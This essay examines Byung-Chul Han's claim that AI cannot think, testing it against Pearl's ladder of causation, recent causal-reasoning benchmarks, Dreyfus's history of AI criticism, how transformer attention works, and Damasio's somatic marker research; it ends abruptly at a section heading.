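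Han kept the argument when he turned to storytelling. In *Theory as Narrative*, an extract from *The Crisis of Narration*, which appeared in German in 2023, Han (2024) says that a theory is itself a narrative because it puts things in an order that makes them intelligible. He writes that intelligence counts while spirit recounts, a play on the German *zählen* and *erzählen*. Keuschnig, in the review essay *Schwarm und Idiot*, finds the same contrast in Han's 2013 book on digital swarms. But by the time of *The Crisis of Narration*, anyone could ask ChatGPT for a story and get one. If recounting is to remain beyond AI, it has to mean more than producing a narrative, and Han does say that only spirit can create a *new* narrative and reorder things by it.

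### The past, the given options and the idiot

Han makes this demand for novelty in the AI chapter too. He says AI learns from the past, so the future it calculates is not a future in the proper sense. It chooses among options that already exist, ultimately between one and zero. He describes thinking as an event, a break after which the world looks different, and says AI is blind to events.

Han's remark about one and zero would also imply that a pianist can't play anything new. He plays Bach on a piano whose 88 keys were fixed in advance, and nobody draws that conclusion about pianists. His argument is stronger when a system's designers have fixed the goal as well as the elements. A program that plans delivery routes can find a route no driver has thought of, but it can't conclude that the firm should stop delivering. The given options are much less clear for a system that takes instructions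 in ordinary language, because nobody has listed the possible answers.

People learn from the past as well, so Han needs the further claim that they can break with it. At the end of 2019, a railway's managers would have predicted full trains for April 2020, and so would a forecasting program trained on passenger numbers up to then. When the platforms emptied, the managers could stop trusting the old figures, but the program would have kept using them until someone retrained it. A program that takes in only its own figures really is blind to events in this way, but an AI system that also reads the news need not be.

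A forecaster who notices surprises would not meet Han's standard for producing something new. In *The Spirit of Hope* (2024), he borrows Jacques Derrida's distinction between a future that people can plan and *l'avenir*, which comes unforeseen. Layton, in *Byung-Chul Han, The Spirit of Hope*, a review of the English edition, explains that Han doesn't count most of today's innovation as new, because the pressure to be creative "produces only variations of the same". By that standard, most engineers, designers and academics produce nothing new either.

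In the same book, Han also links novelty to mood. Feijão (2024), in *O espírito da esperança, de Han*, reports that Han repeats his verdict on AI there and treats hope as a basic mood and "the midwife of the new". If newness needs hope, and hope is a mood, then a machine without moods can't produce anything new. But this conclusion depends on premises about affect that the argument in the passage on Hegel does not use.

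At the end of the AI chapter Han brings in the idiot, a figure from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. An idiot in this sense drops every assumption he has inherited and starts again. Socrates, who claimed to know only that he knew nothing, was one, and so was Descartes when he resolved to doubt everything. In *Psychopolitik* the idiot was a political figure, someone who stays offline and keeps silent while everyone else conforms. By 2021 Han was also using the figure to argue that AI can't think because it is too intelligent to be an idiot. He still uses it in his book on hope, where anyone who can begin again is an idiot (Sánchez-Jordán, 2025, *HAN, Byung-Chul (2024). El espíritu de la esperanza*).

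The joke is a good description of a tendency. Language models learn from what people have already written, and companies then train them further to give answers that people approve of, so they start out with more inherited assumptions than any human being. Experimenters can check whether such a system can also set an assumption aside when the evidence goes against it.

Han's appeals to Hegel and to the idiot conflict. Hegel's concept gathers everything into a whole, which Han stresses is a form of closure, while the idiot breaks wholes open. So Han faults AI both for never completing a system and for never leaving one. He could answer that a thinker has to do both, first giving up an old whole and then forming a new one. He does compare a change of mood to a paradigm shift that produces new facts. But in that case, a machine that could do only one of the two would disprove part of what he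 says.

### Pearl's ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl also puts correlation at the bottom when he sorts causal questions onto three rungs. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the usual notation. Association, *P(y | x)*, is the probability of *y* among cases where someone observes *x*. Intervention, *P(y | do(x))*, is the probability of *y* if someone makes *x* happen. A counterfactual, *P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′)*, is the probability that *y* would have happened if *x* had, given that *x′* and *y′* actually happened.

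At the school, the question whether a child in small shoes reads fluently has a different answer on each rung:

- Among children who already wear small shoes, 26% read fluently.
- If the head teacher put small shoes on a child picked at random, the chance would be 50%, because the child is equally likely to be six or ten: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.
- For a girl who wears large shoes and does read fluently, the chance that she would still have done so in small ones is 100%, because shoes play no part in reading.

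More data of the first kind, even from a million schools, wouldn't produce the other two answers, because the same 74 and 26 would turn up if large shoes really did teach children to read. *RAudit* (2026) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showing that data from one rung do not settle questions on the next. Answering those questions also takes an experiment or some assumption about what causes what. Han's objection to Anderson therefore has a mathematical counterpart, which is more precise than the version he takes from Hegel.

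Pearl's ladder differs from Hegel's above the first rung. It has no rung for the concept or for reciprocity, which a modeller can write as causes over time, with this month's practice affecting next month's fluency, which in turn affects later practice. Once the right causal diagram is drawn and the numbers are filled in, a computer can answer questions on all three rungs by arithmetic, so Heidegger would call the whole ladder calculation. *TRACE* (2026) values association more than Han does. It argues that association is not "mere" reasoning, since people need it for prediction and for forming hypotheses, although it cannot by itself justify an intervention.

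It isn't obvious which rung a language model belongs on. Its developers train it to predict words, which sounds like association. But much of the text it learns from describes experiments or explains causes, so a model that has never seen a child may still learn that shoes don't improve reading. Critics suspect that such models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal sentences without being able to reason with them.

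### What tests of causal reasoning have found

The best evidence for Han's side concerns CLadder, a set of about 10,000 causal problems that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains that each problem includes everything needed to solve it, including the causal diagram and the numbers. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new problems and removed the background conditions and the diagram, which are needed to work out the answer properly. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

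Clarke and colleagues also found a likely explanation. In many CLadder problems about the effect of an intervention, one can find the right answer by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. In the school example, this shortcut would mean comparing 74% with 26% and buying the shoes. The shortcut almost always works on CLadder. A random forest, a simple statistical method with no grasp of causes, reached 87% on average using superficial features of the wording and the numbers. The problems have been online for years, so models may well have learned the shortcuts in training. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on a similar test called CounterBench. The study doesn't settle whether the models can reason causally in some other setting, but it shows that a high score on a causal test can come from correlations.

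*Caliper* (2026) found a different weakness by replacing meaningful variable names in CLadder problems with anonymous ones. Across five models, accuracy on questions about interventions fell by an average of 7.6 points. The models included small ones such as Phi-3-mini, which did little better than guessing even with the original names, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

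Other researchers have tried to prevent models from answering from memory. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,145 short texts and kept only causal links that leading models did not recognize without the text. They wrote three multiple-choice questions for each text, each with five options. In an example about a heart patient with a blocked artery, the questions are what caused the lack of blood flow, what a procedure to open the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. GPT-5 answered 93% of the first kind correctly, 82% of the second and 72% of the third, and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same. Random guessing would get 20% right. At the higher levels, the models more often departed from the text. Both models are now old, and even the easiest kind of question is about a cause, so the whole test lies above the level to which Han assigns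 AI.

Counterfactuals were harder still in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), which tested models on short computer programs. To say what a program would have produced from a different input, a model sometimes has to infer a hidden value from the actual output, then rerun the program with that value held fixed. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when the value was shown, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer it. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which used open-ended questions instead of code, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest but were still far from perfect, and all the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

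In all these tests the examiner supplies the question. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) made the system work out for itself what to ask. In the harder part of their benchmark, an AI agent takes charge of a simulated greenhouse, hospital ward or similar system whose output has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments. The designers built in traps, such as a control that improves the reported figure but not the real outcome, or data in which the right adjustment appears harmful. They also assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so an agent that relies on what it knows about greenhouses will probably go wrong. To pass, the agent must recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes.

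GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with downloadable weights passed in less than 4%. Gemini was nevertheless among the best in the easier part of the benchmark, where the agents only had to answer causal questions. When the data suggested moving a control in the wrong direction, Astra still found a working repair 56% of the time. When there were two independent causes, Astra found a working repair in only 6% of cases, and Sol in none.

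These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is confined to correlations. An agent that changes a control, sees what happens and then acts against the original pattern in the data is using causal knowledge in Pearl's sense, even if unreliably. Astra's successes are also a modest case of playing the idiot, since it had to set aside what it had learned about greenhouses and rely on its experimental results. Han could say that this is at most Descartes' kind of idiot, who doubts in order to reach certainty. He could also correctly point out that the agent chose among given options, because Chen and colleagues drew up the list of controls.

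### What would count as a concept

Han's main reply would be that a correct causal answer does not yet amount to a concept. Hegel supports him here, because a person can know that practice improves fluency, and that fluency leads to practice, without understanding what reading is. A perfect score on every test above would therefore not refute Han's claim. But he then needs to explain what it would look like for a machine to have a concept, and the chapter doesn't do so.

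William Harvey's idea, published in 1628, that the blood circulates is a candidate for such a concept. Anatomists already knew about the valves in the heart and veins, and Harvey estimated that the heart pumps out far more blood in a day than the body could make from food. Circulation explained why these facts belong together. The valves in the veins, for instance, keep the blood moving back towards the heart. The idea also required a passage from arteries to veins, which nobody had seen until Marcello Malpighi found the capillaries in 1661, four years after Harvey's death.

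If having a concept means being able to do this kind of thing, it is a capability, and an AI system could turn out to have it. To test for it, researchers would give the system findings that nobody has yet made sense of, without listing the factors that matter, and see whether it comes up with a whole that explains the findings and leads to discoveries. None of the benchmarks above does this, though the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 comes closer.

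Han could reject the test. In the *Encyclopaedia* passage he quotes, Hegel says that to comprehend an object is to become conscious of its concept, so a machine that produced the theory of circulation might still comprehend nothing. But Han also holds that being attuned comes before being conscious, so his second argument would then depend on his first and would give no independent reason to doubt what AI can discover. Harvey's readers also didn't need to know anything about his consciousness or mood to see that the circulation explained the valves.

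## Hubert Dreyfus and the earlier use of this argument against AI

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), who taught philosophy at MIT and then at Berkeley, used Heidegger to predict specific tasks that computers would fail at. He drew these predictions from premises that Han shares, so their record shows how well such premises have predicted what computers can do so far.

Han cites Dreyfus twice, both times from the German edition of *What Computers Can't Do*. He takes from it the phrase "field of experience", for the whole from which thinking starts, and the idea that a change of frame produces new facts. Han leaves out that Dreyfus uses both ideas to help explain why the AI programs of the 1960s kept breaking down.

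### The AI of symbols and rules

Most AI researchers of the time worked with symbols and explicit rules. A programmer described a situation as a list of statements, such as "block A is on block B", and wrote rules for turning one list into another. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, compared the current state of a problem with the goal, applied an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. The philosopher John Haugeland later named the approach "Good Old-Fashioned AI". Dreyfus (2007) recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that these researchers seemed to him to have unknowingly made a research programme out of old philosophy, including Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculating and Kant's claim that concepts are rules.

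In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart to evaluate Newell and Simon's work (Brey 2001). Dreyfus's report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), describes early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation, and a slow start in pattern recognition. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and mostly learned how complicated language is. Dreyfus compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and so kept expecting to make gold.

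Dreyfus thought the programs were missing something that people do before they calculate. In one transcript, a chess player notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking everything on the board. Dreyfus found the same gap in a program that planned solutions to logic problems. Its programmers had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran, so in his view they had supplied the insight themselves.

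### The problem of relevance

Dreyfus's best example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually decide using the horse's age, its past results and the jockey's name. On a particular day, though, the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus adds a case from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which the jockey's mother died yesterday. A bettor who happens to see the obituary bets against the jockey. A program might include the fact that people often do worse just after a death in the family, but nobody would have filed it under horse racing, because it is relevant to almost anything people do. If the program instead looked up everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it would also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs.

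A program that checked every fact for relevance would never finish, and one that ignored whole classes of facts would sometimes miss a relevant one. A rule for picking the relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because the program has to identify the situation before it can choose the rule. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, suggested giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would then need another frame to recognize that it was at a birthday party, and so on without end.

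The same difficulty affects language. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers know that "pen" in "The box was in the pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and that giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was a fantasy, because the facts people know are in a sense infinite.

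### What Dreyfus thought a body was for

Dreyfus argued that people's concerns already shape how they see a situation, so they never face a heap of facts to sort through. The bettor wants to pick a winner, so he sees the race as a strenuous effort that could go wrong in many ways, and he reads the obituary as a sign of one of them. Dreyfus is applying Heidegger's account of how mood opens the world.

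But Dreyfus found Heidegger too abstract, because Heidegger explained why anything matters to people at all but not why some things matter and others don't. Dreyfus therefore traced concerns back to the body and its needs, which he thought begin as a vague unease. For example, a man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before, but once he has found her, he understands himself as having needed her all along, and other things in his life become more or less important. Dreyfus believed that a digital computer could not reproduce this, because it passes through a series of definite states and its programmer has to give it definite goals.

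Dreyfus then asked what a machine with a table of values instead of concerns would lack, apart from "a sense of being gripped by one's commitment", and how this would affect its behaviour. Han passes over this question. Dreyfus answered that a table has to be specific from the start, whereas a person's concerns become only as specific as the situation requires. He added that the machine consults its table only at set points, whereas a person's interest in the goal influences them continuously. He therefore criticized programs by Simon and Walter Reitman in which "emotions" merely interrupted one task to start another. In people, he said, emotions accompany and guide thought throughout.

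These are causal claims about what being gripped does, and they imply that a machine without concerns will be inflexible in everyday situations. Dreyfus restricted them to digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body if its components were enough like a human being's, whereas Han makes no exception for such an agent.

### Haugeland, and the attempts to build Heidegger in

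Haugeland gave the argument its best-known wording in a 1979 article, *Understanding Natural Language*, where he wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". In one of his examples, a person left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. A reader knows that "it" means the raincoat, since a wet bathtub is no reason to leave a coat there. This takes only common sense about coats and baths. Haugeland came closest to Han in his further claim that many stories depend on things like guilt and self-respect, and that only someone who cares about who they are can understand such stories.

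By then some AI researchers had begun to take such criticism seriously, and a few later tried to build on it. Dreyfus reviewed the results in his 2007 paper. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored model of the room, so their information never went out of date. But they responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program for a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Following Heidegger, Agre had the program treat a block as something to kick rather than as an object with properties. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood this part of Heidegger better than he had. But the programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game, so the program never had to work out what was relevant.

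Dreyfus had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits smell. According to Freeman, when a hungry rabbit sniffs a carrot, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern that reflects its past experience with carrots. Learning a new smell shifts all the existing patterns a little. The pattern already includes what the smell means to the rabbit, so the rabbit doesn't have to identify the smell first and then look up its meaning. Dreyfus thought that a computer simulation of such a system might avoid the problem of relevance. In a footnote he adds that the model would also need a form of reinforcement learning, so that the brain could track whether the reward it expects is getting closer. This was a significant concession, because it allows a calculated quantity to serve part of the function of a concern.

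He nevertheless ended the paper pessimistically. He argued that to act intelligently in the human world, such a system would also need a model of a body very much like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He saw no chance that anyone would build a computer containing detailed models of human bodies and brains.

### Which predictions held

In 1972 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and stated what sort of program could handle each, so his claims are fairly easy to check.

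| Kind of activity | His examples | Programs he thought possible | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Lists and decision trees | Programs already did this |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, proofs by a mechanical procedure | Exact algorithms | Programs already did this |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs without a mechanical procedure | Search with rules of thumb, up to a point | Computers beat the best players of both games, and AI proves new theorems |
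| Nonformal | Riddles, translation in context, recognizing distorted patterns | None | Neural networks do these things routinely |

Dreyfus was right about the AI he attacked. No computer became chess champion within Simon's ten years, and nobody solved the problem of relevance by writing more rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of the 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) presented his side of the dispute as a view of a bygone period. He had also pointed towards what would work, writing in 1965 that a computer could understand a natural language only if someone programmed it to learn about the world. An essay he wrote with his brother (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) contrasts symbolic AI, which relied on logic, with a rival school that simulated networks of neurons and relied on statistics and learning. Today's language models descend from the rival school.

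Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He had written that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, and that the limit of what search could achieve might be near. Richard Greenblatt's program beat him in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had described human players well, but he wrongly inferred that a machine without their way of seeing the board couldn't make up for it by searching. Han also generalizes from human beings to all possible thinkers when he drops the word "human".

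Go provides a different sort of counterexample to Dreyfus, who had said that a good chess program would need something like a master's sense of which areas of the board are promising or threatening. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on the 1965 report, points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero evaluates positions by recognizing patterns. It therefore has something close to what Dreyfus said was needed, but it acquired this by playing against itself, without a body or needs. Wollowski judges that neural networks outperform people in every field Dreyfus examined except problem solving. AI's abilities in 2026 make that exception hard to defend.

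Dreyfus was more careful about conversation. In *Speaking the language of the computer*, he says that talking to computers in ordinary language is not impossible in principle, but doubts that the techniques of the day would ever make it possible. Language models don't contradict that claim, because they use other techniques, but they do contradict his view that a machine would need a human-like body to pick out what matters in what people say.

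### How language models handle relevance

A transformer language model splits "The box was in the pen" into word-like pieces and represents each as a long list of numbers. To interpret "pen", it computes another list, called a query, and a key and a value for every earlier word. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to score how much that earlier word bears on "pen". The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses them to compute a weighted average of the values. This step, called attention, is written softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in a key.

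Suppose the only words are "toy", "box" and "was", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √*d*. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%. The model's representation of "pen" now contains a good deal of "toy", and later steps can move it further towards the meaning "playpen". A real model does this many times, with different queries and keys. These numbers result from training, in which the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the model's settings after each error.

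This avoids the dilemma about the horse race. Dreyfus assumed that a program would have to check facts one by one for relevance. A language model encodes "bereaved people often do worse" in settings that also encode many other things, rather than as a separate entry to be looked up. Those settings affect how the model handles whatever text it receives. If it receives both the racing form and the obituary, it can connect them although nobody has labelled either. Dreyfus asked no more of human bettors, who in his words are "no more omniscient than machines" but recognize that such a fact matters when they come across it.

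In this respect a language model is more like Freeman's rabbit than like Minsky's frames, although it isn't hungry and its settings normally stay fixed while people use it. Dreyfus came close to considering such a system in 1972, when he granted that it made sense to suppose that the brain processes raw physical inputs in digital steps. He objected that this would take an incredibly complex formalism, which nobody had been able to discover or invent. Training, rather than a person, found the formalism inside a language model. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, had warned of this kind of mistake in his angry 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he complained that whenever Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm would do something, he concluded that no algorithm could.

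### Why some readers think Dreyfus still stands

A defender of Dreyfus can say that language models get their sense of relevance from us. The people who wrote the texts had bodies and worries, and they wrote about grieving jockeys because grief matters to them. This is probably Han's best reply too, since he can then say that mattering begins with beings who can be gripped and that machines only inherit its traces. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a machine can use relevance without being gripped, just as a doctor who has never had appendicitis can learn from case histories which pains are urgent. The reply also suggests that machines should do badly where nobody has yet written down what matters. The simulated greenhouses were a small test of this, and even the best agent passed less than half the time. The idea therefore can't be dismissed, although the agent passed too often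 to support the claim that such systems can't do it at all.

Shakeri (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, also begins *The Metaphysics We Train* by conceding that attention can pick out relevant features without an endless regress of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. Shakeri thinks the question that matters now is "What is the machine doing when it performs the task?", and answers that it calculates relevance without caring about it. Shakeri offers Heidegger's terms as an interpretation, and doesn't claim that a piece of mathematics literally is one of the structures Heidegger found in human life.

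Shakeri argues that softmax excludes kinds of significance that can't be compared. The attention weights it produces always add up to 1, so more attention to one word means less to the others, and everything has to appear on a single scale. But the weights only determine how the model mixes information while it computes. A model can write that friendship and money have no common measure even though its weights add up to 1, just as a computer can store a poem as ones and zeros without the poem being about numbers.

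Shakeri's distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity is more promising. A model can be 60% confident in one reading of a situation and 40% in another. In Shakeri's view, it can't recognize that some situations call for commitment rather than a probability, because it has no care in Heidegger's sense and so has nothing at stake. Shakeri argues that, for the same reason, an AI system has no resources of its own for asking whether optimizing is appropriate. A woman deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father is not, or not only, estimating which choice will turn out better. If Shakeri means that a model couldn't point this out to her, that is a claim about capability, which people can test by asking a model for advice, and it may well be false. If Shakeri means that the model wouldn't itself be committed to anything, the claim is more plausible, but it doesn't tell us how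 good the advice will be.

Birhane's computer science thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), is closer to Dreyfus in its willingness to say what machines can't do. Birhane draws partly on research into embodied cognition and argues that no machine can predict complex human behaviour precisely, even in principle. This is a good reason to distrust software that claims to forecast who will commit a crime. But the argument rests on how open-ended people's lives are, so it applies equally to human forecasters and doesn't show that machines lack something those forecasters have.

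### What Han leaves out

Dreyfus also anticipated Han's main warning. In 1972 he wrote that the risk was not superintelligent computers but "subintelligent human beings", who had come to think of themselves as machines. He dismissed the danger from computers because he believed he had shown that they would never be very intelligent. So many of his predictions have since failed that this reassurance no longer has a basis, though people may still come to think like machines. Han repeats the warning about people. Readers who also come away from Han thinking that machines are too limited to be dangerous are relying on the part of Dreyfus's case that failed.

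Han also changes what he borrows. For Dreyfus, the field of experience depends on interests and bodily needs, which explains how a bettor can notice an obituary without searching for it. Han says that mood opens the field, and he hardly mentions the body apart from the goosebumps. Dreyfus draws on Thomas Kuhn's history of scientific revolutions to discuss changes of frame, and he connects it to a practical task in AI, choosing how to represent a problem. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had called this choice a creative act and the programmer's job, and Dreyfus saw no prospect of a computer taking it over. Han says only that AI cannot create new facts for itself, and he doesn't name a problem that it will therefore fail to solve.

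Han could fairly reply that he never tried to forecast engineering, and that Dreyfus went wrong by adding predictions about tasks to Heidegger's description of human life. This is why neither Deep Blue nor ChatGPT refutes Han. But Dreyfus had said what being gripped does for a thinker and which activities would be impossible without it, so a chess match could count against him. Han doesn't name any task that a machine would do badly because nothing grips it, so no match or examination could show that he is wrong.

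## Patients who think with reduced bodily feedback or emotion

Han names no task that would show whether a machine must be affected in order to think, but his claim that humans must be is easier to test. Neurologists have studied people who have lost part of the ability to be affected, some through damage to a brain region that links emotion to choice and others through the loss of nerves that carry arousal through the body. If Han is making a causal claim about people, both groups should think worse than healthy people do. The two losses differ, though, because someone might have emotions that their body doesn't show.

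### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, lost his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of later research by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), reports that he could not plan ahead afterwards and tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities.

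His test results did not show this. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) describe Elliot as patient E.V.R. in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*. They report that he got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. His memory was intact, and when researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he solved them about as well as healthy people did. But outside the laboratory, he kept making decisions against his own interest and did not learn from the results.

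Patients like Elliot had also lost some of their ability to express and feel emotion. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposes that this loss explains their bad decisions. Suppose a woman is considering a business offer from a man who reminds her of a partner who once cheated her. As she recalls the facts, her ventromedial cortex reactivates the bodily state from that earlier experience, perhaps a tight stomach. Damasio calls this bodily state a somatic marker. It marks the offer as bad before she has worked through its terms, so she can drop it and spend her time comparing the others. Without markers, all her options would look about equally good, and she would have to calculate the costs and benefits of each. Damasio thinks this is why his patients decide slowly and badly.

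In this theory, emotion helps logical reasoning by reducing the number of options to consider. It is a biological answer to Dreyfus's question of how a man betting on a horse race avoids checking every fact he knows.

Damasio thinks a marker can arise in two ways. In the "body loop", the stomach tightens and the brain registers the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain produces the activity that a tight stomach would have caused, without involving the stomach. He suspects that people now use the "as if" loop more often.

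Elliot is the best example Han could use. He seems to calculate perfectly well, but little moves him and his life goes wrong. However, a somatic marker is much narrower than a mood in Heidegger's sense. A marker attaches to one option and reflects how similar options turned out before, whereas a mood reveals a whole situation. Han also criticizes AI for learning only from the past, and markers come from past experience too.

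### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's doctors had no laboratory test that he failed, so Bechara and colleagues devised one. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins the player money, and some also carry a penalty. Players know they should make as much money as possible, but not how the decks differ or that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) lists the original cards in order, and the first ten in each deck work out as follows:

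| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck B therefore lose $250 overall (10 × $100 − $1,250), an average loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from deck D gain $250 (10 × $50 − $250), an average gain of $25 a card. The bad decks look better at first, since deck B pays $100 eight times before the penalty comes on the ninth card.

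Bechara and colleagues gave the task to 44 healthy people and to six patients with the same kind of brain damage as Elliot. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere played like the healthy group, although several had poor memories. Elliot did the task four times over about seven months and never improved.

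Dunn and colleagues describe a later version of the task in which the good decks had larger immediate penalties but even larger future rewards. Patients did badly at that too, so greed doesn't explain their choices. The Iowa group concluded that such patients are short-sighted about both future gains and future losses.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group also measured sweating through the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. Before healthy players could say which decks were risky, they began to sweat a little when about to reach for one of them, and they began to choose well. The patients never developed this warning response. The study had only ten healthy players and six patients. About 30% of the healthy players never figured out how the game worked but still did well. Half of the patients did figure it out but kept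 choosing badly.

That last result fits Han's picture better than anything else in this research. Someone can know which deck loses money and still not be moved to avoid it. But these patients still had some affect. In an earlier experiment, patients with this damage sweated in response to wins and losses, but not in anticipation of them.

### What the players knew

The experimenters had asked players only broad questions, such as what was going on in the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) instead asked 20 students detailed questions, having them rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. Another 20 answered the original questions, and the two groups played about equally well.

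When the students who were asked detailed questions chose well, they could nearly always say which decks were better and why. They identified the good decks more reliably than they chose from them. Maia and McClelland don't claim to have ruled out unconscious signals, but their results suggest that good choices can be explained without them. People may sweat simply because they already know a deck is risky.

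They also offer another explanation, that the patients have trouble changing what they do when circumstances change, even if they can report the change. The $100 decks start out as the better choice, so a player has to stop choosing decks that have been winning. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

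Bechara and colleagues (2005) replied that many such patients do very well on the Wisconsin test, which also requires people to change their habits when the rule changes. Elliot's perfect score is an example. They added that trouble changing habits doesn't explain why patients who understand the game still play it badly. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a bodily feeling normally connects knowing with doing.

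Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that bodily reactions guide these choices. Dunn and colleagues report that when 96 students played a variant of the game, only the best third showed a stronger bodily response before choosing from bad decks, but the middle third also learned to play well. Another team gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing from those decks, so the response may depend on the size of the stakes. Chiu and Lin had 48 students play a modified version twice. The students preferred the decks that won most often, including deck B, and the long-run result made no significant difference to their choices. In three studies reported in The Psychologist, Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow used a balloon-pumping task and found little evidence that bodily reactions shape decisions.

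Damasio never denied that knowledge plays a role. According to the review *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, he holds that emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it. But the students Maia and McClelland tested had useful knowledge so early in the task that it is hard to show anything came before it.

The patients' difficulties are real whichever side is right. In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol accept that research on such patients suggests emotion plays a key role in practical decisions, and they treat Damasio's hypothesis as one proposed account of the mechanism. Han's claim depends only on emotion having that role, not on Damasio's account of how it works.

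The card game is also weak evidence about machines. Suppose a program takes one card from each deck and then always chooses the deck with the highest average so far. With the original cards, deck B's average falls at the ninth card from $100 to (9 × $100 − $1,250) ÷ 9, or about −$39. The program takes five cards from deck A and nine from deck B, then draws only from C and D for as long as they last. People can't easily keep such figures in their heads. When Bechara and colleagues asked healthy players with superior memories and high IQs to keep track of the penalties, the players could not calculate what each deck had gained or lost. A person who can't do this calculation may well need a feeling about deck B, but the program can avoid the deck without one.

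Choosing a business partner is harder to reduce to a comparison of four averages, because the options aren't listed in advance and it may not be clear what counts as success. Han could reasonably say that Elliot's real problem was with choices like this, and that the card game tests only the simplest part of that problem.

### People who cannot get goosebumps

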